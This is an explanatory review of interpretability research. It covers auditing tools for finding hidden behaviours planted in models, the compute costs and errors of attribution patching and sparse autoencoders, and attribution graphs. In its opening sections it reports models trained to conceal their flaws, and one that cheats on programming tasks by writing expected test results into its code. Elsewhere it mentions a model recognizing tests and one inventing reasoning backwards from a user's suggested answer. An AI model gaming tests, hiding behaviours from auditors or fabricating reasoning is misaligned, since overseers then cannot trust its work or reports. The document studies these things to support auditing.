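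The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models trained on documents and then gently trained not to confess, the five white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the same gentle training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by nearly 4 points for both kinds of model. Across all the targets, autoencoders and the logit lens helped little, and steering the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

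Autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose latents led it to look at AI policy. With the best black-box tools, it discovered the skepticism in 15 of 16 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools with a simpler test, which checked whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Good results on this test often did not carry over to the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used that tool at all. In other runs the agent saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder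 showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent only asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

A tool's score in such a benchmark therefore depends partly on the investigator. Keeping the agent fixed makes the comparison fair for that agent, but the tools might rank differently with a better one, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Pando's direct analysis of the tools helps to separate the tool's contribution from the agent's. In that analysis, the autoencoder scores were no better than chance at showing which fields the rule used, so a better agent would probably not have done much better with them. Zhong's group also had an AI research agent try 78 variants of the investigator in about a day, and the best one beat RelP by only 1 or 2 points.

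### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a planted behaviour may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training, because earlier work found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. In their own tests, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model with a natural flaw, so the researchers recommend testing tools on several types.

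Zhong and colleagues reply, like the makers of other planted tests, that failing an easy test is still informative. This argument is reasonable for gradients but less so for autoencoders. Both benchmarks used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the original models, before anyone planted the behaviours, so no latent could have specialized in those behaviours. An autoencoder may do better on a behaviour the model already had when the autoencoder was trained. Still, the results show that ready-made autoencoders are of limited use for finding what later training adds.

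### The case for methods that lose today

A method could do worse than its alternatives on every current task and still be the right one to develop. Kantamneni and Engels, who had hoped autoencoders would do better than other methods, note that many scientific advances took years to become useful. But they distinguish this point from the belief that autoencoders are useful in their current form.

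Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the most direct case for continuing to pursue full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares black-box experiments to looking for a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's whole state, quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

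He disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations and check whether the model still works as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest such measures, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress. This is a good answer to the charge that researchers can't tell whether they are improving. It is a weaker answer to DeepMind's complaint that better scores on this kind of measure didn't lead to autoencoders it could use.

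Others doubt that the goal is achievable. One commenter on Gao's post argues that a network contains far more detail than any person can hold in mind, and that fully answering even one question would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. Christopher Potts of Stanford responds to such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists aren't discouraged from studying. However, the processor that Jonas and Kording studied was also closed, deterministic and built by people, and standard neuroscience tools still failed to explain it.

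Another commenter gives a reason to expect deep understanding to help more in the long run. If developers use a useful but shallow tool to train or select models, they reward models that hide problems from that tool. A deeper explanation might let them correct the cause instead. Neither benchmark tests this directly, because nobody trained the models against the white-box tools. But in AuditBench, stronger training against confessing in words was enough to change the average effect of those tools from neutral or helpful to harmful.

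## The computing cost of applying the methods to very large models

Most experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have more than a trillion. Applying the methods to models that large takes more computation and storage. Circuit methods have to run the model many times. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have to train these extra models, usually one for each layer, on billions of activations, which they often store on disk.

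### Counting the connections

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a head can send information to any head in a later layer. The number of head-to-head connections is the number of pairs of layers times the number of pairs of heads between two layers:

(12 × 11 / 2) × 12² = 66 × 144 = 9,504

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 126 layers with 128 heads each. That makes 7,875 pairs of layers, with 16,384 possible connections between the heads in each pair, or about 129 million connections in total. *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts around 10,000 connections in GPT-2 small, even with the layers of neurons included as components.

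Exact activation patching requires one run of the model for each connection. Llama has about 13,600 times as many connections as GPT-2 small, and each run takes about 3,000 times as much computation, so the whole test takes about 40 million times as much. A run takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a 20-token prompt, a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second could in principle test all of GPT-2 small's connections in an eighth of a second. The same test on Llama would take the equivalent of two months on that chip. Circuit studies usually average over many prompts, which would increase the time further.

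The count grows further if researchers look at smaller parts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat each neuron at each position in the text as a separate component. This gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Exact patching is already burdensome in much smaller models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left it out of two of their three comparisons because it required too much computation even for GPT-2 small.

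### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. Let *M*(*a*) be the quantity of interest, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation *a*. Exact patching swaps in the activation *a*′ from another prompt and measures *M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*). By Taylor's theorem,

*M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*) = *g*·(*a*′ − *a*) + ½(*a*′ − *a*)ᵀ*H*(*a*′ − *a*) + higher-order terms

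Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change to each number in *a*, and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes as *a* changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = *g*·(*a*′ − *a*)

One forward pass on each prompt gives *a* and *a*′ for every component. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives *g* for every component. A connection's score is the change in the sending head's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiving head's input. Llama still has 129 million connections to score, but scoring each one only requires multiplying two stored lists of numbers instead of running the model again.

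In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes because a backward pass uses about twice as much as a forward pass. It therefore uses about 30,000 times less compute.

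### Where the estimate goes wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the effect of a large change is proportional to the effect of a tiny one. This assumption often fails for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its score for "Mary" is 6 points higher, which gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9975. If patching reverses the scores, the difference between them changes by 12 points and the weight falls by 0.995, to 0.0025. But the curve that converts scores to weights has a slope of only about 0.0025 at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts a drop of about 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, which makes an important component look unimportant.

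Kramár and colleagues found a second way to miss important components. A head can affect the output directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% changes it to −0.99 and the total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value.

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the choice of *M*. Some researchers measure how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. This distance is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching would then give every connection a score of zero, so they used measures such as the logit difference instead. Nanda says the estimate is decent for small activations,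 such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole residual stream.

A search for a circuit can succeed even when attribution patching's estimates have large errors, because it only has to rank the important connections above the rest. In a small model that completes programming documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of connections. Yet on two of three tasks, attribution patching was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand.

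### Correcting the estimate

Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average along the path from one activation to the other. In the attention example, the average slope is about 0.083, and 12 × 0.083 gives the true drop. EAP-IG, which did well in MIB, moves all components along the path together and needs only a few extra passes. Moving each component separately is more accurate but takes much more computation. Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

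Kramár and colleagues correct the two failures more directly. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what follows, which adds less computation than two forward passes. To expose effects that cancel, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then check the highest-ranked components with exact patching, and patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate the chance that they missed a large effect.

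Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the non-linear function at the patched component. They therefore calculate the second term of the Taylor formula, which takes an additional backward pass. They can also split the patch into several smaller steps and correct each one. The errors below are averages over the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

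| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, recalling facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The error on indirect object identification is about the same for Llama as for GPT-2 small, although Llama has 65 times as many parameters, so these results don't suggest that larger models are harder to approximate. The error depends more on the task than on model size. On factual recall, it stays near 50% even after correction, and on Pythia a one-step correction made the estimate much worse.

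A correction can move an important component closer to its true rank. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which detects repeated names, ranks 7th by its true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and the correction moved it up to 12th. However, Zhang and Wang measure the correction's compute per head, so the compute needed to correct every estimate again grows with the number of heads. They recommend correcting only the estimates that a reliability score flags, which on GPT-2 small gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute.

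A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unmeasured components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors on a given prompt mostly have the same sign. With a budget of 256 exact measurements per layer, they used some to find the typical error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The approach also helped on a model with 32 billion parameters. That is less than a tenth the size of Llama 405B, so the accuracy of attribution patching on the largest models still has to be extrapolated.

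### Training dictionaries for large models

The size of a sparse autoencoder depends on its number of latents and on the model's width, meaning how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Every latent needs one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each of those numbers. A dictionary with 16 million latents for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B would have

2 × 16,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 524 billion weights

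which is more than Llama itself has.

OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4 in 2024. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives a scaling law for such dictionaries, a formula that predicts the reconstruction error from the computing power spent on training:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴

*C* is the training computation as a fraction of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Using ten times as much computation reduces the second term by about 18%, and halving that term takes about 3,800 times as much, while the first term stays constant. If the formula held far beyond the range OpenAI tested, a dictionary trained with as much computation as GPT-4's pretraining would have an error of about 0.15.

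Covering every layer of a model multiplies the computation and storage required. Google DeepMind (2024) spent about 15% of the training computation of Gemma 2 9B on the first Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, over 20 times as many as the five models have together.

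*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, and with up to a million at four layers of each model. It also includes cross-layer transcoders, which predict the output of each layer's neurons from their input. Each latent can contribute to its own layer and all later ones, which helps researchers trace a computation through the model. This requires a separate set of decoder weights for each pair of layers. A model with 26 layers needs 351 sets, counting each layer paired with itself, and one as deep as Llama 405B would need 8,001. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues used software that skips inactive latents to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. The number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest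 models.

Dictionaries for larger models usually cover less of the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest with 35 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers only some layers of its largest model, which has 8 billion. The interpretability company Goodfire released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its report *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public autoencoders for a model of that scale.

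Goodfire later trained an autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the storage and computing time needed to collect the data. Activations from one layer on 3 billion tokens filled about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year. Goodfire modified software built for serving chatbots, reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, and could finish in six hours with ten such machines. That is 480 GPU-hours, well within the budget of a small company, though it doesn't include training the autoencoder. The post shows examples of features and steering but no benchmark scores, so it establishes that an autoencoder for such a model is affordable but provides little evidence of its quality.

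Gemma Scope 2 stored more than 3,000 times as much data for models less than 3% of the size. Much of the computing required therefore depends on how many layers, places within a layer and dictionary sizes researchers choose to cover. Researchers also have to repeat the work for each new model, although McDougall and colleagues saved some of it by adapting the dictionaries for the basic Gemma models to the chat versions. They acknowledge that full sets of dictionaries still take more computing than simpler methods such as probes and steering vectors.

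### Mixture-of-experts models and long texts

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces the neurons of a layer with many separate groups, called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, such as four out of 128 in an example from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the computation depends on the parameters in use, while the memory depends on all of them, since any expert may be needed next. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes a model with a trillion parameters that uses only 32 billion per token. Running it therefore takes less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 405B needs for the same text, but more than twice the memory at the same numerical precision.

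A mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute that circuit methods need but gives them new ways to fail. Patching an activation can make the router switch abruptly to a different expert, and a gradient can't show what an unused expert would have done. Collecting data on experts is also harder. If the router spreads tokens evenly over 128 experts and uses four at a time, each expert processes one token in 32, so a dictionary for one expert's neurons needs 32 times as much text. An autoencoder on the residual stream avoids this problem because every token passes through the stream, but it may need more latents. Qwen-Scope's largest mixture-of-experts model is only as wide as an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope adds dictionaries four times as large for it to capture finer distinctions.

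Longer texts increase all three computing requirements. Kimi K2 accepts about 256,000 tokens at once. At Goodfire's rate of about 11 kilobytes per token, one text of that length produces 2.8 gigabytes of activations for one layer. The increase is largest for exact patching at every position. Doubling the length doubles the number of patches and at least doubles the computation in each run, so the total computation at least quadruples. For very long texts, it increases closer to eightfold, because attention compares every token with every earlier one.

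### Which costs grow faster than the model

Suppose developers double both the number of layers and the width of a model, keeping the size of each head the same. The model then has about eight times as many parameters. If researchers use the same texts and make the number of latents proportional to the width, their costs grow as follows:

| Cost | Growth |
|---|---|
| Storing the activations of every layer | 4 times |
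| The three passes of attribution patching | 8 times |
| Weights in separate dictionaries for every layer | 8 times |
| Weights in a cross-layer transcoder | 16 times |
| Exact patching of every head | 32 times |
| Exact patching of every connection | 128 times |

The costs in the first three rows grow no faster than the model, so a company that can afford to train the model can probably afford them too, even if a university can't. Larger models may need more text and more latents than assumed here, which would raise the cost of dictionaries. The last two rows require better methods, because their costs grow so quickly that a company would soon spend far more on the tests than on the model.

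Studying how components work together is harder still. Llama 405B has 16,128 heads, which form about 130 million pairs, and the number of possible larger groups is far larger. The corrections above apply to one component at a time. Zhang and Wang note that calculating the corresponding terms for every pair would take a number of extra passes proportional to the square of the number of components. Finding a circuit takes much more compute than checking a proposed one, which requires a single altered run per prompt.

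### Access to the models

Patching, probes and autoencoders need a model's activations, and attribution patching also needs gradients, so a researcher without access to them can't use these methods, however much computing power is available. Developers of closed models let outsiders send text and receive text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens, which is enough only for black-box methods. OpenAI published a viewer for the latents of its GPT-4 dictionary, so anyone can look at the texts that activate them, but only OpenAI can ablate a latent and see how GPT-4's output changes. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment in which Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5's signs of recognizing a test.

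Open models reduce this problem. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came just behind the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, and that the company promised to release its weights in July 2026. Researchers can therefore study models nearly as capable as the leading closed ones, but they can't assume that a closed model works the same way inside.

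Studying the internals of such a model also takes hardware that few universities have. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US project based at Northeastern University, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, such as copying one attention head's output from one prompt to another, and NDIF runs it remotely and returns the results. Many people can use the same copy of a model because their experiments change its activations but not its weights. Research groups therefore don't each need to buy their own machines, but NDIF can host only models whose developers have released the weights.

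## How much of a large model the explanations cover

Even with enough computing power and full access to a large model, researchers can explain only part of it. That part is a method's coverage, and there are four different ways to measure it:

- Activations: how much of the variation in the model's activations can the explanation rebuild?
- Concepts: how many of the concepts that the model represents have an entry in the dictionary?
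- Behaviours: for how many prompts can researchers say how the model arrived at its output?
- Readability: how much of the result can a person understand in the time they have?

A method can do well on one measure of coverage and badly on another. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary that reproduced about 78% of the variation in the outputs of the model's neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to explain individual answers, but got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

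### Reconstruction error as lost training

The share of activations rebuilt is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a small error may remove information that the model's predictions depend on. The usual score, loss recovered, measures how much worse the model predicts text with the rebuilt activations, relative to setting the activations to zero. Zeroing them harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a stricter measure, which is how much less pretraining would have made the model equally bad at predicting text.

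OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 gets 98.2% on the usual score. By the new score, GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. To see how both can be true, suppose, with made-up numbers, that GPT-4's loss is normally 2.00, rises to 2.18 with the rebuilt activations and reaches 12.00 when zeros replace the activations. The usual score is then (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 0.982. But loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a model trained with a tenth of the compute might also have a loss of 2.18.

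The 10% figure means that what the dictionary leaves out contributes as much to GPT-4's predictions as the last 90% of its pretraining compute, not that the dictionary explains a tenth of the model. It was measured at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model, on texts of only 64 tokens. Replacing several layers at once would probably worsen predictions more, because the errors can build on each other. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, so a dictionary could lose a rare but dangerous ability without visibly changing the score.

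### Concepts missing from a dictionary of 34 million latents

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were alive. The rest were dead, meaning they did not activate once in 10 million tokens. OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents could die if nothing prevented it. Its researchers reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder, partly by adding a training objective that makes dead latents predict the remaining error. That autoencoder therefore had about 15 million live latents, more than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, although it had less than half as many latents in total.

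Without knowing how many concepts Claude 3 Sonnet represents, researchers can't calculate what share of them 12 million latents cover. They can, though, check coverage for a short list of things the model can name. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that how often a concept occurs in text predicts whether it has a latent. An autoencoder has few examples of rare concepts to learn from. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would have appeared only about 40 times.

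A concept without its own latent may still be part of the explanation, because several broader latents might represent a borough together. A single concept can also be split across many latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, although many latents promoted "during" in particular contexts. Counting latents can therefore overstate the number of concepts covered. Larger dictionaries divided concepts even more finely, so enlarging a dictionary to catch rare concepts breaks up the common ones.

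### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Larger dictionaries also don't remove all of the reconstruction error. OpenAI's researchers fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders that predicts the error from the total number of latents, *n*, and the number active per token, *k*:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

Only the first term depends on *n*, and it shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 16 million latents and 128 active at a time, the first term is about 0.05 and the second about 0.18, so even an infinitely large dictionary would remove less than a quarter of the error. The training-compute formula in the previous section has a constant term of only 0.09. Because the two constants differ so much, neither formula is a precise forecast, but both imply that some error would remain. OpenAI's researchers suggest that activations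 may contain unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Features missing from the dictionary should mostly contribute to the linear part. If a dictionary lacks a feature with direction *d*, and no other feature overlaps with it, the error for an activation *h* is (*d*·*h*)*d*, which is linear in *h*.

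In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, but the non-linear part stayed about the same size, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. In other layers, the non-linear part did shrink a little. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a behaviour that depends on those tokens may remain unexplained for a long time.

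When Engels and colleagues put the linear and non-linear parts of the error back into Gemma 2 9B, each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The non-linear part was harder to explain. A new autoencoder trained on it left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. A better procedure for choosing latents slightly reduced the total error but hardly changed the non-linear part.

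These differences are modest, and nobody has trained the much larger dictionaries that would show whether the trend continues. Still, the results make it unlikely that the remaining error consists only of rare features that a bigger dictionary would capture. Allowing more latents to be active at once reduces the non-linear part of the error but gives people more to read for every token.

### How an attribution graph explains one word

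A dictionary lists what a model represents but not how it gets from one representation to the next. Ameisen and colleagues show this with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps that lead to a single output token. They build each graph as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's neurons, and put its latents in their place. The result is a replacement model.
2. Run the original model on one prompt. Copy its attention weights into the replacement model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons. The replacement model now gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
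3. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one. Because the attention weights are fixed, this is just the first latent's activation multiplied by a weight.
4. Prune the graph by removing the latents and connections with the least influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining latents by hand, and group those with similar roles.
6. Change these groups in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

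Pruning has to take indirect routes into account. Let *A* be a matrix of the contributions from step 3, without their signs and scaled so that the inputs to each latent add up to 1. Then *A*² gives the influence along two-step routes, *A*³ along three-step routes, and so on. The total is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. This avoids having to trace millions of routes separately.

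Lindsey and colleagues used the method on "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the original model and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce "Sacramento".

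### What the error terms and the pruning hide

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 2, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Without them, the largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test set excluded cases where the original model predicted the next token wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. An error term affects later latents but has no inputs, so any route traced back to one ends there.

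Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important latents that doesn't come from error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. If an answer takes three steps and a fifth of the input to each step is error, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. One of their example graphs scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

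Pruning lowers coverage further but makes the graph readable. These are the results for one prompt about an acronym, where the completeness score counts everything removed as error:

| Pruning threshold | Latents and other nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to fit on a page, with 27 nodes, would leave out more than 40% of the relevant inputs. The published diagrams are even simpler, because researchers group the nodes and show only the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because they omit necessary but obvious parts, such as latents that only indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

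The replacement model may also reach the right output through different computations from the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains, and the researchers treat them as hypotheses to test in the original model.

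### How often the graphs succeed and how long they take to read

Lindsey and colleagues, who developed the method, informally estimated the success rate of about a quarter on prompts they chose themselves. The rate could differ on the prompts that matter most for safety. The researchers add that even their successful cases show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some failures come from the error terms. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled text and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Other failures come from inactive latents. The model has "can't answer" latents that are active by default, and names it recognizes suppress them. Explaining why it makes up an answer about an unfamiliar person requires explaining why these latents were inactive, but the graph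 includes only active ones.

Reading the graphs is also slow. Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. Each graph covers one output token, so at three hours per graph, explaining every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. Many of those tokens would be uninteresting, but someone would first have to decide which to skip.

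Even careful researchers can mislabel latents when they rely on ordinary texts. Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can run every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a latent is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found several latents that they had mislabeled. For example, they had labeled one "the sum ends in 5" when it actually detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse for subjects like refusals, where dozens of latents differ only slightly and nobody can list all the cases.

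### Finding components without understanding them

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had already shown, in a much larger model than GPT-2, that locating a mechanism can be far easier than understanding it. The study covered only how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla turns a known answer to a multiple-choice question into the right letter. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test, while a 7-billion-parameter version did little better than guessing.

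Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads. If each layer's neurons are counted together as one more component, the model has 5,200 components. Its final scores are essentially the sum of these components' contributions, so Lieberum and colleagues could measure each one's direct effect without a separate run. Only 45 components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers copied the activations of these 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. So the existing tools worked on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small.

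Lieberum and colleagues then studied the most important heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. To choose the letter, a head compares a query from the end of the prompt with a key at each letter. The researchers compressed the queries and keys to three dimensions without reducing performance, and guessed that these dimensions represent an item's position in a list, such as "second".

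If so, the labels shouldn't matter. Changing the punctuation made little difference, as expected. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both list position and something specific to the usual letters. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program describing the heads, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right.

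The researchers studied only one simple skill, and mainly its last steps. They describe the work as very labor-intensive and the results as noisy and sometimes contradictory. The explanation would have seemed complete if it had been tested only on ordinary multiple-choice questions. How much of a behaviour an explanation covers therefore depends on how broadly the behaviour is defined.

### Progress on attention and open models

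Attribution graphs don't explain the choice of letter in multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of latents active just after the "B" in the question. It didn't show why the model attended to that option, because the method copies the attention weights from the original model without explaining them.

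In principle, one can explain an attention score with the same latents. A head's score for a pair of positions is approximately

score = sum over all *i* and *j* of *aᵢ* *bⱼ* (*qᵢ*·*kⱼ*)

where *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are the strengths of the latents at the two positions, and *qᵢ* and *kⱼ* are the query and key that the head computes from their directions. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 latents active per token, which gives more than 55,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* includes a method from July 2025 that explains attention through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. This fills the most obvious gap but makes the graphs larger.

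Outside researchers can now build the graphs too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for popular open models, with a website for exploring the results. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Because several groups have replicated the results, they are less likely to depend on one company's model or software.

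The graphs looked less useful in the 2026 Pando benchmark, where circuit tracing gave an AI agent no reliable help. The test may be a poor match for the method, since a graph describes one prompt and the agent had to find a rule that held for many. But people usually want to know what a model will do on new prompts. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

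### Long reasoning and agents

Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and agents also run commands, read the results and choose their next step, so there is much more text between the start of a task and its outcome. At 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active latents, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning have more than two million. The number of possible connections between latents grows with the square of the text's length, so it is about 250,000 times larger for the reasoning than for the prompt.

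A graph for a single token may also explain the wrong step. If a model has written "so the total is 42" and then gives 42 as its final answer, the graph for the answer will mostly show copying. The interesting step happened earlier, and researchers have to find it before they can build a useful graph. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user suggested an answer to a math problem, and Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from it to invent intermediate steps. The graph showed this, but the researchers already suspected it and knew where to look. The graph didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

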